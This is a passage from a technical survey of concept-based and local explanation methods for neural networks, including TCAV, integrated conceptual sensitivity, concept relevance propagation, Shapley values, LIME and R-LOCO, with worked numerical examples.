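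Agreement between people does not rule this out. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe ACE concepts in one word, on average 56% used the most common word or a synonym. This shows that the examples were coherent, but everyone had seen the same ones. A simple precaution, which *Probing the Probes* credits to Fong and Vedaldi, is to look at inputs from several levels of activation, not only the highest. This also makes sense for concept vectors learned from labelled examples. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observe that researchers often scrutinise the patterns an algorithm finds, but rarely question a vector they named before training it.

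## How a concept's influence on predictions is measured

Some methods measure a concept's influence on a prediction by calculating how the output changes when the activations move along the concept vector. Others divide the output score among the units of a layer and calculate the concept's share.

### Concept sensitivity

Let $a(x)$ be the activations of one layer for an input $x$, and let $h_k$ be the function that the rest of the network computes from them, so that $h_k(a(x))$ is the score of class $k$. Kim and colleagues use the score before the network converts it into a probability. To find out how this score responds to a little more of a concept, they add a small multiple $\epsilon$ of the concept vector $v$ to the activations and divide the change in the score by $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero, the ratio approaches the concept sensitivity:

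$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(a(x)+\epsilon v) - h_k(a(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v .$$

The gradient $\nabla h_k$ lists the score's derivative with respect to each unit in the layer. A small step $\epsilon v$ changes unit $i$ by $\epsilon v_i$, which changes the score by about $\epsilon v_i$ times the derivative for that unit. Adding these changes and dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the dot product. A basic saliency map uses the same kind of derivative, but for one pixel at a time.

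Suppose a layer has three units, the gradient for a zebra photograph is $(2, -1, 0.5)$ and the vector for "striped" is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The concept sensitivity is

$$2 \times 0.6 + (-1) \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.4 .$$

A step of length 0.01 along the vector therefore raises the zebra score by about 0.004. The step increases the activations of the first two units; the first increase raises the score and the second lowers it. The third unit also affects the score, but it isn't part of the concept, so the step doesn't change it. The concept vector has length 1 because doubling its length would double the sensitivity even though the network stayed the same.

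The concept vector is the same for every input, but the gradient usually differs. Two zebra photographs can therefore have different sensitivities to stripes, even ones with opposite signs.

### The TCAV score

The TCAV score summarises these values for a class. If $X_k$ is the set of inputs with label $k$, the score is the share of them with a positive concept sensitivity:

$$\text{TCAV}_k = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|} .$$

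If five zebra photographs have sensitivities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and −0.3, four of the five are positive, so the score is 0.8. Kim and colleagues applied the method to two standard image classifiers and found that red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras and the Siberian husky concept for dogsleds.

The score is semi-local because it is computed from single inputs but describes a class. Kim and colleagues contrast it with local methods, which can give contradictory explanations for two members of the same class. A TCAV score of 0.8 hides such contradictions without resolving them, since more striping would still lower the zebra score in one photograph out of five. The TCAV score applies to almost every member of the class when it is near 0 or 1, but does not describe a typical member when it is near 0.5. For one new zebra photograph, a score of 0.8 supports at most an expectation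 that more striping would raise the zebra score.

An investigator could instead report the sensitivity of the single photograph. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) warn in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* that these values are usually unstable because the gradients of very deep networks are noisy. Counting the signs of the sensitivities over many photographs reduces the effect of this noise, as long as the errors differ from one photograph to the next.

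### Testing against random vectors

The t-test in the article by Kim and colleagues compares a concept's TCAV scores with 0.5. According to *Best of both worlds*, the code that they released makes a different comparison, which involves three steps:

1. Learn many vectors for "striped", each with a different batch of random images as the counterexamples, and calculate the TCAV score for each vector.
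2. Learn a second collection of vectors from random images alone, and calculate their TCAV scores for the same class and layer.
3. Test whether the two collections of scores have different averages.

Comparing a concept's score with the scores of random vectors requires fewer assumptions than testing it against 0.5. If random vectors in some layer have an average score of 0.6 for zebras, a score of 0.6 for stripes is not evidence that stripes influence the prediction, although it could be statistically significant in a test against 0.5.

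*Best of both worlds* reports that the TCAV scores of irrelevant concepts are typically close to either 0 or 1, not 0.5. The reason is easiest to see in the last hidden layer, where the class score is a weighted sum $w_k \cdot a$ plus a constant. The gradient is then $w_k$ for every input, so every input has the same sensitivity $w_k \cdot v$ and the TCAV score has to be exactly 0 or 1. For a random vector $v$, the sensitivity is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the score is 0.5 only on average over many vectors. A score of 1 from a single vector in a late layer is therefore almost no evidence that the concept matters.

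The test also cannot distinguish a strong influence from a weak but consistent one. Suppose 60% of 500 "striped" vectors give a score of 1 and the rest give 0. The average is 0.6, which would be more than four standard errors above 0.5 if the runs were independent, but every run uses the same images of stripes, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### The size of the effect

An experiment in *Best of both worlds* shows what can go wrong when a score uses only signs. The researchers trained a small network to predict whether bars in noisy images were horizontal or vertical. The bars were red or green, independently of their orientation. The network classified every test image correctly. Changing only a bar's colour changed the output by just 0.0011 on average, so the network practically ignored colour.

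Yet linear classifiers could detect the colour perfectly from the activations in all three layers. The concept sensitivities for colour were much smaller than those for orientation, but consistent enough for the TCAV test to find colour significant in two of the three layers. The influence was positive in the first two layers and negative in the third. An auditor who relied on the test would have concluded that the network used colour.

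Kim and colleagues mention that one could replace the count of signs with a measure that considers the size of the sensitivities. This would help with the coloured bars, but a derivative describes only an infinitesimal step. *Best of both worlds* points out that a high sensitivity does not show whether moving towards the concept would raise a prediction from 0.1 to 0.9 or only from 0.9 to 0.92.

The opposite error is also possible, because of a problem called saturation. Suppose the zebra score depends only on the amount of striping $t$, and the network computes $\min(t, 1)$. A photograph with $t = 2$ scores 1, and without stripes it would score 0, so the stripes are responsible for the whole score. But a little more or less striping at $t = 2$ doesn't change the score, so the derivative is 0 and the photograph doesn't count towards the TCAV score.

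### Accumulating gradients along a path

*Best of both worlds* addresses both problems by combining concept vectors with integrated gradients, a method for attributing an output to pixels. Integrated gradients compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the derivative for pixel $i$ along the way. The attribution is this average multiplied by the change in the pixel:

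$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_k}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha ,$$

where $F_k$ is the output for class $k$. The attributions of all pixels add up to $F_k(x) - F_k(x')$, a property called completeness.

To get a value for a concept, the researchers apply the same calculation to the activations and replace the pixel by the direction $v$. With $a'$ as the baseline's activations, the integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) is

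$$\text{ICS}_k(x) = \big((a - a') \cdot v\big) \int_0^1 \nabla h_k\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big) \cdot v \; d\alpha .$$

The first factor is the distance between the input and the baseline along the concept vector, and the second is the average concept sensitivity on the path between them. In the saturation example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path from $t = 0$ to $t = 2$ and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the ICS is their product, 1, which is the entire score.

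A second example shows how a concept's contribution relates to the whole score. Suppose the gradient $(2, -1, 0.5)$ is the same everywhere, so the score is $2a_1 - a_2 + 0.5a_3$. An input with activations $(1, 2, 4)$ has a score of 2, and a baseline of zeros has a score of 0. The distance along $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ is $0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2$, so the ICS is $2.2 \times 0.4 = 0.88$. Two other directions, $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$ and the third unit, are perpendicular to $v$ and to each other. They contribute −0.88 and 2, so the three contributions add up to the score of 2.

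This sum works only because the three directions are perpendicular and cover the whole space. A few learned concept vectors usually overlap and leave some directions out, so their ICS values need not add up to the total change in the output, and a single value can even exceed it. Observed values rarely exceeded 1, the largest possible change in a probability.

The researchers average the ICS over the members of a class, or over any other group of inputs. The ICS can therefore serve as both a local and a semi-local explanation, and a user can compare a photograph with its class. In an example with the network EfficientNet-B3, the ICS of "striped" rose over three photographs taken progressively closer to a zebra, while the ICS of "horse" fell. In the closest photograph, the ICS of "striped" was higher than it typically was in the class. The researchers selected these photographs by hand, so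 the example does not show how often the comparison gives a sensible result. Averaging can also hide effects that cancel out across inputs.

For the class "basketball", TCAV gave the ball, jersey, floor and hoop the same score of 1, while the average ICS ranked the ball first, then the hoop, then the floor and jersey. Ghorbani and colleagues had found jerseys to be more important than the ball, but they used a different network and concepts produced by an algorithm. TCAV also gave scores of 0.85 and 0.91 to the perceived gender and skin tone of the players, but their ICS values were indistinguishable from those of vectors learned after shuffling the concept labels. The researchers caution that this does not prove that the network is unbiased.

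### Baselines and weak vectors

ICS depends on the choice of baseline. A baseline should represent the absence of information, but the network that classified bars labelled an all-white image as a vertical bar with complete confidence. For a black image, its confidence was 62%. If the white image is the baseline, the output barely changes between it and a real vertical bar, so ICS has almost no change to explain.

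The sign of an ICS value is ambiguous. Reversing $v$ changes the sign of both factors in the formula, so with a fixed baseline, the "striped" direction and its opposite receive the same value. A positive value can mean that the input has more stripes than the baseline and stripes support the class, or that it has fewer and stripes count against the class. Concept sensitivity does not have this ambiguity, so reporting the two together is useful.

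Another option is to construct the baseline from the concept itself. If $a' = a - \lambda v$, the path runs along the concept vector and the formula simplifies to

$$\text{ICS}_k(x) = h_k(a) - h_k(a - \lambda v) .$$

This is how much the score drops when some of the concept is removed, which is easy to understand and requires no integral. However, the investigator has to choose $\lambda$, which sets how much is removed. If $\lambda$ is small, the score hardly changes for any concept, and if it is very large, almost every direction appears to matter. One natural choice is the value that moves the activations exactly to the boundary between examples with and without the concept.

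Removing a concept from the activations differs from removing it from the image. In the numerical example, subtracting the component along "striped" changes the activations from $(1, 2, 4)$ to $(-0.32, 0.24, 4)$. If the layer ends in a ReLU, no input can produce the negative first activation. *Best of both worlds* also reports an image that looked identical to the original but had activations on the other side of the concept boundary, while the network's prediction stayed the same. This is a reason for caution when interpreting such a change in activations causally.

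For a network with two classes, the last layer and a baseline with an output of 0.5, the researchers derive

$$\text{ICS}(x) = \left(\frac{v \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}\right)^2 \big(\sigma(w \cdot a + b) - 0.5\big) ,$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the weights and constant of the output, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The fraction is the cosine similarity between the concept vector and the weights. Because the formula squares it, an inaccurate vector can make an important concept appear irrelevant. If the true direction of a concept coincides with $w$ but the learned vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with it, the ICS falls to 1% of its proper value. This is a practical concern, since Ramaswamy and colleagues found similarities below 0.1 between vectors for the same concept from two probe datasets.

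An experiment compared ICS with TCAV on images of objects pasted onto unrelated scenes. For each concept, such as "dog", it took the concept's score in a network trained to recognise objects and subtracted its highest score in a network trained to recognise scenes. TCAV should give a difference of 0.5, because a relevant concept should score 1 and an irrelevant one 0.5. For ICS, the difference should be positive and as large as possible.

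The ICS differences for six concepts in the last layer of ResNet50 were between 0.73 and 0.92, with narrow confidence intervals, when the baseline was the activations with the concept removed. Most of the TCAV intervals covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. ICS also did poorly in the earliest layer tested, where its interval included 0 for five of the six concepts. When the baseline was a black image, the ICS differences in the last layer fell to between 0.15 and 0.21. ICS separates relevant from irrelevant concepts better in late layers, but its values can be compared only when the baseline and layer are the same.

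ICS is also more expensive. The researchers used 50 points on each path, so one value takes 50 gradients where concept sensitivity takes one.

### Concept relevance propagation

Concept relevance propagation (Achtibat et al.) starts from the network's units rather than from a learned concept vector. It also shows where in the image the concept matters, which a single number such as ICS cannot do.

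The method extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the score of one class and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. Let $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ be the amount that unit $i$ contributes to unit $j$ in the next layer, and let $z_j$ be the sum of these contributions. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, each unit below it receives a share in proportion to its contribution:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j} .$$

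The shares $z_{ij}/z_j$ add up to 1, so the total relevance is the same in every layer, a property called conservation. Researchers use modified rules in some layers because dividing by a $z_j$ close to zero makes the resulting maps unstable.

The relevance of a pixel adds up everything that reaches it through all the units above. To separate the concepts, Achtibat and colleagues choose a set $C$ of units in one layer and set the relevance of all the other units in that layer to zero before continuing:

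$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(x \mid C) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, \mathbb{1}[j \in C]\, R_j .$$

The factor $\mathbb{1}[j \in C]$ is 1 for the units of the concept and 0 for the rest. In a convolutional network, $C$ is usually one channel, the set of units that apply the same filter at different positions in the image. The backward pass then produces a heatmap for the concept. The sum over the heatmap's pixels is the concept's relevance for this input. By conservation, this sum equals the relevance that arrived at the units in $C$.

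Suppose a network gives a photograph a "dog" score of 2, and a "fur" channel receives relevance of 1.5 and an "eye" channel receives 0.5. The fur channel gets one third of its input from patch A of the photograph and two thirds from patch B. The eye channel gets all of its input from patch B.

| | Patch A | Patch B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map for "fur" | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Map for "eye" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
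| Ordinary map | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

The ordinary map is the sum of the concept maps, so a viewer cannot tell from it that patch B matters for two reasons or that fur matters more than the eye. Achtibat and colleagues found the same thing with a real photograph of a dog. The fur had more relevance in total, but it was spread over many pixels. The eye's relevance was concentrated in a small area, so the eye stood out in the ordinary map.

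For a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, the ordinary map highlighted mainly the head. The concept maps located "red spot" and "black eyes" there, but the most relevant concept was the dotted pattern on the body. A map can also cover several layers by following relevance from one channel to the channels below it. Achtibat and colleagues used this method on a photograph of a bee-eater and found that an "animal on branch" channel relied on channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. Another photograph could activate the same channel through different lower channels.

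The method requires no concept labels and can produce a map with one backward pass, but its concepts are limited to what the channels represent. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that several channels may encode one concept together, and they describe a channel that responds both to cars and to coarse patterns. An investigator can test the influence of stripes only if a suitable channel or group of channels exists.

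Each map and relevance value is local because it belongs to one input. Averaging a channel's relevance over all the zebra photographs would give a semi-local explanation in the same units as the class score. Unlike a TCAV score, this average would reflect the size of the contributions.

### Choosing reference images by relevance

Achtibat and colleagues argue that a network may not use a channel when making predictions for the images that activate the channel most strongly. To illustrate what a channel represents, they instead select the images for which it has the highest relevance for a prediction.

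Selecting images by activation and by relevance can give different examples of what a unit represents. For example, a network might have two units whose activations $x_1$ and $x_2$ feed into one output, $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. An image with activations $(5, 6)$ activates the first unit strongly, but the output is $\max(0, -1) = 0$, so no relevance flows back. An image with activations $(2, 0.5)$ gives an output of 1.5, to which the first unit contributes 2 and the second −0.5. Selecting by activation therefore picks the first image for the first unit, while selecting by relevance picks the second image.

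Achtibat and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.111 between the average activation and the average relevance of the units in one channel of a ResNet layer. For a single strongly activated unit, the correlation across images was 0.547. High activation thus contributes to a unit's relevance but is a poor substitute for measuring relevance directly.

One group of channels all responded to buttons but differed in their relevance to predictions. In photographs of remote controls, the channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. The pattern was nearly reversed for laptops. An investigator who looked only at activations might have merged these channels into one "button" concept and missed how the network distinguishes the two classes.

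Because relevance depends on the class, one channel can have a different set of reference images for each class. In one network, the images that most strongly activated a group of channels suggested that the channels detected white strokes. The images with the highest relevance showed that the network used these channels mainly for written characters, including watermarks on photographs of safes. For some other classes, one of the channels had a legitimate use, such as detecting a puma's whiskers or the threads of a spider's web. Each set of images is a semi-local description of the channel, since it shows how the network uses one concept for one class.

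Selecting images by relevance can still produce names that fit only the strongest examples. The top eight images by relevance are extreme cases, and the channel may have a different role in images where its relevance is moderate. Any error in how the method assigns relevance also affects which images are selected.

### Projecting relevance onto a concept vector

Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, combine concept vectors with relevance propagation to map where in an image a network used a concept that people defined in advance. They learn a concept vector $v$ from labelled examples, pass relevance back from the output to a chosen layer, project it onto $v$, and pass the result back to the pixels.

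They write the projection as $R \cdot v$, where $R$ is the list of relevance values in the layer. The backward pass needs one number per unit, and an ordinary projection onto a vector of length 1 provides this as

$$R_v = (R \cdot v)\, v .$$

Motzkus and colleagues describe this step as a filter that removes information unrelated to the concept, and they accept that it gives up conservation. In the example with the score $2a_1 - a_2 + 0.5a_3$ and activations $(1, 2, 4)$, the units have relevance $(2, -2, 2)$, which adds up to the score of 2. With $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, the dot product is $1.2 - 1.6 = -0.4$ and the projection is $(-0.24, -0.32, 0)$, which adds up to −0.56. Concept relevance propagation would keep the relevance of the selected units unchanged, so its map would still account for a definite part of the score. After a projection, the map's values only show which pixels matter more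 than others.

Motzkus and colleagues tested networks that locate objects in photographs. Users can ask where a concept mattered for the whole image, for several detected objects or for just one. In some photographs, features of a surfboard, skis or a stop sign were relevant to detecting a person. This is evidence of spurious cues, because none of these objects is necessary for recognising a person. However, the surfboard vector may also represent something about the people who usually appear with surfboards.

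The ratio between the relevance before and after the projection indicates how much the network used the concept in an image. When Motzkus and colleagues sorted photographs by this ratio for "wheel", photographs with similar ratios showed wheels of similar size and orientation, on similar types of vehicle. They conclude that the vectors represent particular kinds of wheel better than wheels in general. A low ratio can therefore mean that the network did not use the wheel, or that the vector did not fit the kind of wheel in the image.

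The results also depended on the layer and on how the researchers learned the vector, and no method of learning it was best for all concepts. With vectors from an ordinary linear classifier, the maps changed a lot between layers, but in the right layer they concentrated on the concept. A method designed to be robust to noise gave more stable maps, but they included more of the area around the concept.

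### Comparing the measures

These methods can disagree even for the same network, input and concept. For the input with activations $(1, 2, 4)$, the concept sensitivity for stripes is 0.4, the ICS from a baseline of zeros is 0.88, and the dot product of relevance and concept vector is −0.4. The dot product is negative because relevance combines weights with activations. The second unit lowers the class score and is twice as active as the first, so its negative contribution outweighs the first unit's positive one.

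The appropriate value depends on the question. Concept sensitivity predicts the effect of slightly more striping. ICS matches the effect of removing the stripes, since removing the component along $v$ lowers the score by 0.88, from 2 to 1.12. The projection predicts neither effect, so its sign does not reliably indicate whether stripes support the class. It is better suited to showing where in an image the network may have used the stripes.

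| Method | What it takes in | What it returns | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept sensitivity | An input, a class and a concept vector | The rate at which the class score changes along the vector | One input |
| TCAV score | All inputs of a class, a concept vector, and random vectors for the test | The share of inputs with positive sensitivity | A class (semi-local) |
| Integrated conceptual sensitivity | An input, a class, a concept vector and a baseline | The part of the change in output that belongs to the concept's direction | One input, or a group by averaging |
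| Concept relevance propagation | An input, a class and the units of a concept | A heatmap and a relevance value for the concept | One input, or a group by averaging |
| Reference images by relevance | A set of images, a class and the units of a concept | The images in which the concept matters most for the class | A class (semi-local) |
| Projection of relevance | An input, a class or detected object, and a concept vector | A heatmap and a ratio of concept use | One input or one detected object |

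## When a group explanation is more reliable than an explanation of one input

People often argue that explaining a group of inputs gives a more trustworthy result than explaining a single input. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CohEx* that local attributions can change a lot after a small change to the input or the model. They suggest that averaging the attributions of similar inputs would reduce this noise, much as averaging many weak models makes predictions more stable. This argument concerns random variation, the differences that appear when someone repeats a calculation or changes the input slightly. Averaging reduces that variation by an amount that depends on how the errors are related, but it does not remove a systematic error that pushes all the explanations in the same wrong direction.

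### How much an average reduces random variation

Suppose an investigator computes a score for the influence of stripes on each of $n$ zebra photographs and takes the average $\bar e$. Each score has a random error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two scores have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the sum is made up of $n$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

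$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{\sigma^2\,\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big)}{n} .$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and 25 photographs, the variance of the average score is 0.04 if the errors are independent. A correlation of only 0.1 between errors raises it to 0.136, about the same as averaging seven independent scores. Adding more photographs lowers the variance only slightly, to 0.109 with 100 photographs, and never below $\rho\sigma^2 = 0.1$.

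Concept sensitivities are likely to have correlated errors because they all use the same concept vector. If the learned vector is $\hat v$ and the correct one is $v$, the error for a photograph $x$ is $\nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot (\hat v - v)$. In the last hidden layer, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so the error is also the same. The errors then have a correlation of 1, and an average over a thousand photographs is as uncertain as the score of a single photograph. In earlier layers the gradients differ, and averaging over photographs reduces the noise they contribute. To reduce the error from the vector, the investigator has to average over several vectors.

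Now suppose that every score is also too high by the same amount $b$. The average is then too high by $b$, and its expected squared error is $\text{Var}(\bar e) + b^2$. With $b = 0.5$, this error is 1.25 for one photograph and 0.386 for the average of 25, and the bias accounts for 0.25 of each. As the group grows, repeated calculations of the average vary less, but they center on a value that is too high by $b$.

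### Local Shapley values on a function with two branches

Amoukou and Brunel show that two popular local methods can make a systematic error even when the variables are independent and the computation is exact. One of them, local Shapley values, treats the input's variables as players who share the credit for a prediction. For a set $S$ of variables, let $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ be the average output when those variables have the input's values and all the others vary. The score of variable $j$ is

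$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $p$ is the number of variables. This is the average change in $v$ when $j$ joins the variables before it, taken over every order in which the variables can join. The best-known software for calculating these scores is called SHAP.

Consider again the function that equals $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2$ if $x_6 \le 0$ and $a_3x_3 + a_4x_4$ otherwise. For an input with negative $x_6$, changing $x_3$ does not affect the output as long as $x_6$ stays negative. Suppose that $X_6$ is positive half of the time, $a_1 = 1$, $a_3 = 4$, and $x_1$ and $x_3$ are both one unit above their averages.

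In half of the orders, $X_6$ joins before $X_3$. The branch is then settled, and adding $X_3$ has no effect. In the other half, $X_6$ still varies when $X_3$ joins, so the unused branch counts with a probability of 0.5 and adding $X_3$ raises $v$ by $0.5 \times 4 = 2$. For $X_1$, the increase is 1 if $X_6$ has already joined and 0.5 if it has not. The scores are therefore

$$\phi_3 = 0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.0, \qquad \phi_1 = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75 .$$

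The variable that the function ignores for this input gets a higher score than one that it uses.

The Shapley score of 1.0 for $X_3$ can be defended. Shapley values divide up the difference between this prediction and the average prediction, and the average includes inputs with positive $X_6$, for which $X_3$ matters. But it is an error to take the score to mean that $X_3$ affected the decision in this case, which is how people usually read a local explanation.

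Amoukou and Brunel extend the result to functions with any number of linear pieces and argue that it also applies to ReLU networks. Their theorem assumes independent variables and box-shaped pieces, but the borders between a network's pieces usually run at an angle. The theorem therefore gives reason for caution about networks but doesn't prove the result for them.

Averaging the scores over all inputs with negative $X_6$ does not correct the ranking. The scores of $X_1$ and $X_3$ both average to zero, because values above and below the mean cancel out. Averaging the absolute values of the scores still gives $X_3$ a third more than $X_1$ if the two variables have the same spread. Amoukou and Brunel found a result consistent with this when they clustered the Shapley values for a diabetes dataset and averaged them within each cluster. The averages identified important variables no better than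 the individual values did.

Meng and colleagues describe the same problem for groups in general. Two models that behave identically on a group but differently elsewhere can have different averaged explanations for that group, because the local method also uses inputs from outside it. Their method, CohEx, recalculates each local explanation using only the group's members as the comparison. In the example, every member has a negative $X_6$, so the calculation never uses the other branch and the scores become $\phi_3 = 0$ and $\phi_1 = 1$. The correction comes from the choice of comparison inputs and would work equally well for a single input. Defining the group first is useful because it determines which inputs are the right comparison.

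### LIME and the width of the neighbourhood

LIME, the other method that Amoukou and Brunel criticise, fits its linear model $g$ to random inputs $x'$ by minimising

$$\sum_{x'} \pi_h(x')\,\big(f(x') - g(x')\big)^2 .$$

The weight $\pi_h(x')$ falls as $x'$ gets farther from the input being explained, at a rate set by the width $h$. Many local methods have this general form. According to *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, LIME, a version of SHAP and six other methods all approximate the model near the input, and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error.

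In the two-branch example, some of the random inputs have a positive $x_6$, so the fitted line mixes the two branches. Amoukou and Brunel found that LIME gave non-zero scores to a variable from the unused branch. A narrow enough neighbourhood would avoid this for inputs far from the border, but nobody knows where a real model's borders are. The choice of width matters a lot in practice, since halving it reversed the sign of 20% of the coefficients on data about 1,000 German credit applicants with 20 variables each.

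LIME also gives different results from run to run because it draws new random inputs each time. Averaging over runs reduces this variation, but the average still depends on the kernel width.

### R-LOCO and its dependence on the clusters

R-LOCO is Amoukou and Brunel's name for the clustering method described in the first section. With squared error as the measure of prediction quality and $f_{-j}$ as the best prediction without variable $j$, the loss for a single input is

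$$\Delta_j(x) = \big(f(x) - f_{-j}(x)\big)^2 .$$

In the example, leaving out $X_3$ does not change the prediction, so $\Delta_3 = 0$, while $\Delta_1 = 1$. If a cluster lies entirely within one linear piece, every member's scores are the average losses of the variables in that piece, which do not depend on the coefficients of any other piece.

In this example, $\Delta_3$ is zero for the single input, before any clustering. R-LOCO gets the ranking right because it removes one variable at a time and leaves $x_6$ at its actual value, whereas Shapley values also consider sets in which $X_6$ varies. Clustering helps instead with inputs whose $x_1$ happens to be average. Such an input has $\Delta_1 = 0$ even though the function uses $X_1$, but the average over the cluster shows that $X_1$ normally matters in this branch.

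Amoukou and Brunel tested the methods on three artificial functions whose relevant variables they knew. The table gives the share of these variables that each method ranked at the top, over 50 runs. LOCO is the global version, which averages the losses over all inputs.

| Method | Linear branches | Curved branches | Branches with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO with the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
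| R-LOCO with clusters of the original inputs | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| LOCO | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Local Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

The result for Shapley values in the first column is lower than the theory predicts. All coefficients in that test are 1, so a used variable scores 0.75 times its distance from the mean and an unused one only 0.25 times. With the experiment's uniformly distributed inputs, exact Shapley values should rank about 80% of the relevant variables at the top. Some of the shortfall must have another cause, such as how the values were estimated. The derivation still shows that the ranking can be wrong, but errors are probably less frequent than the experiment suggests.

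Most of R-LOCO's own errors come from the clusters, since it made very few with the true regions. Even a few misplaced inputs can change the ranking of variables. Suppose 10% of a cluster's members belong to the other branch, and $X_1$ and $X_3$ vary equally. With $a_1 = 1$ and $a_3 = 4$, the average losses are in the ratio $0.9 \times 1^2$ to $0.1 \times 4^2$, or 0.9 to 1.6, so the unused variable, $X_3$, again ranks above $X_1$.

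Amoukou and Brunel recommend checking how much the losses vary within each cluster. In one test on the function with linear branches, the average variance was 0.002 for R-LOCO and 0.012 when they clustered the original inputs. But a model can treat inputs differently even when their losses are similar. Their counterexample is the function $x_2 \cdot \text{sgn}(x_1)$, which returns $x_2$ if $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2$ if it is negative. Increasing $x_2$ has opposite effects in the two cases, yet both losses equal $x_2^2$ in each.

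They propose adding the signed differences $f - f_{-j}$ to the losses before clustering and say this separates the two cases, but it does not when the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero. For example, the inputs $(-1, 0.5)$ and $(1, -0.5)$ both have an output of −0.5, losses of 0.25 and signed differences of −0.5. The inputs in a cluster can therefore have identical scores even though the model treats them in opposite ways.

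The researchers also used two real datasets, replacing the variables that each method ranked highest with zeros and measuring how much worse the model predicted. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On the California housing data, it did best for the top three variables, and another regional method did slightly better beyond that. Setting variables to zero can create unrealistic inputs, so this test is less reliable than the tests on artificial data. All of these experiments used tabular data and explained predictions by input variables. They support regional explanations in general, but they did not test concepts inside a network.

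### When a local explanation is informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much a user can learn about a model from a local explanation that contains no computational error. They start with a set of functions that the model might be, such as all decision trees of depth three. Once the user has seen the output for an input $x_0$, only the functions with that output remain, a set called $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. Once the user has also seen the explanation, only the functions that would have the same explanation remain, a smaller set called $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. The explanation is informative if

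$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}), \qquad R_n(\mathcal{G}) = \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i) .$$

Here the $x_i$ are random inputs and the $\sigma_i$ are random labels of +1 or −1. The Rademacher complexity $R_n$ measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. If the explanation does not lower it, the remaining functions can still fit other inputs as well as before.

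By this standard, the gradient at $x_0$ is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1. One can give such a function any gradient at $x_0$ by changing it only inside a tiny ball around that point. Shapley values use inputs from much further away, but they are also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Both become informative for simpler functions. For gradients, it is enough to limit their size and how quickly they can change. For Shapley values, it is enough to limit the depth of the trees.

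Alternatively, the provider of the explanation can add a guarantee that it is locally stable. For gradients, this means that all inputs $x$ and $y$ within distance $r$ of $x_0$ satisfy

$$\lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla f(y) \rVert \le \delta\, \lVert x - y \rVert .$$

Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient with this guarantee is informative for functions with bounded gradients, even though the gradient alone is not. The guarantee limits how far the function can depart from its linear approximation:

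$$\big| f(x) - f(x_0) - \nabla f(x_0) \cdot (x - x_0) \big| \le \frac{\delta}{2}\, \lVert x - x_0 \rVert^2 .$$

With $\delta = 2$, a prediction based on the gradient is off by at most 0.01 at a distance of 0.1, so the explanation describes a whole region. In a ReLU network, the gradient can jump at the border between two linear pieces, so the guarantee can extend only as far as the nearest jump.

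An anchor, the kind of if-then rule introduced earlier, also describes a region. It is informative even for trees of unlimited depth if every input it covers has the same label, but not if just 1% of those inputs have a different label.

Günther and colleagues argue that a set of local explanations is uninformative if each explanation in it is uninformative. This seems to count against group explanations such as the TCAV score, which combines gradients from many separate inputs.

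However, their standard is stricter than many uses require. If an anchor is right for 99% of the inputs it covers, a new random input of this kind will get the same label with a probability of 0.99, however complicated the model is. A TCAV score is also a frequency. Suppose 400 of 500 randomly chosen zebra photographs have a positive concept sensitivity for a given vector. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 500} \approx 0.018$, so the share among all zebra photographs from the same source is close to 80%. This conclusion requires a random sample but no assumption about the shape of the function. The share still describes only how the model responds to very small steps along the vector.

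### Variability of concept vectors

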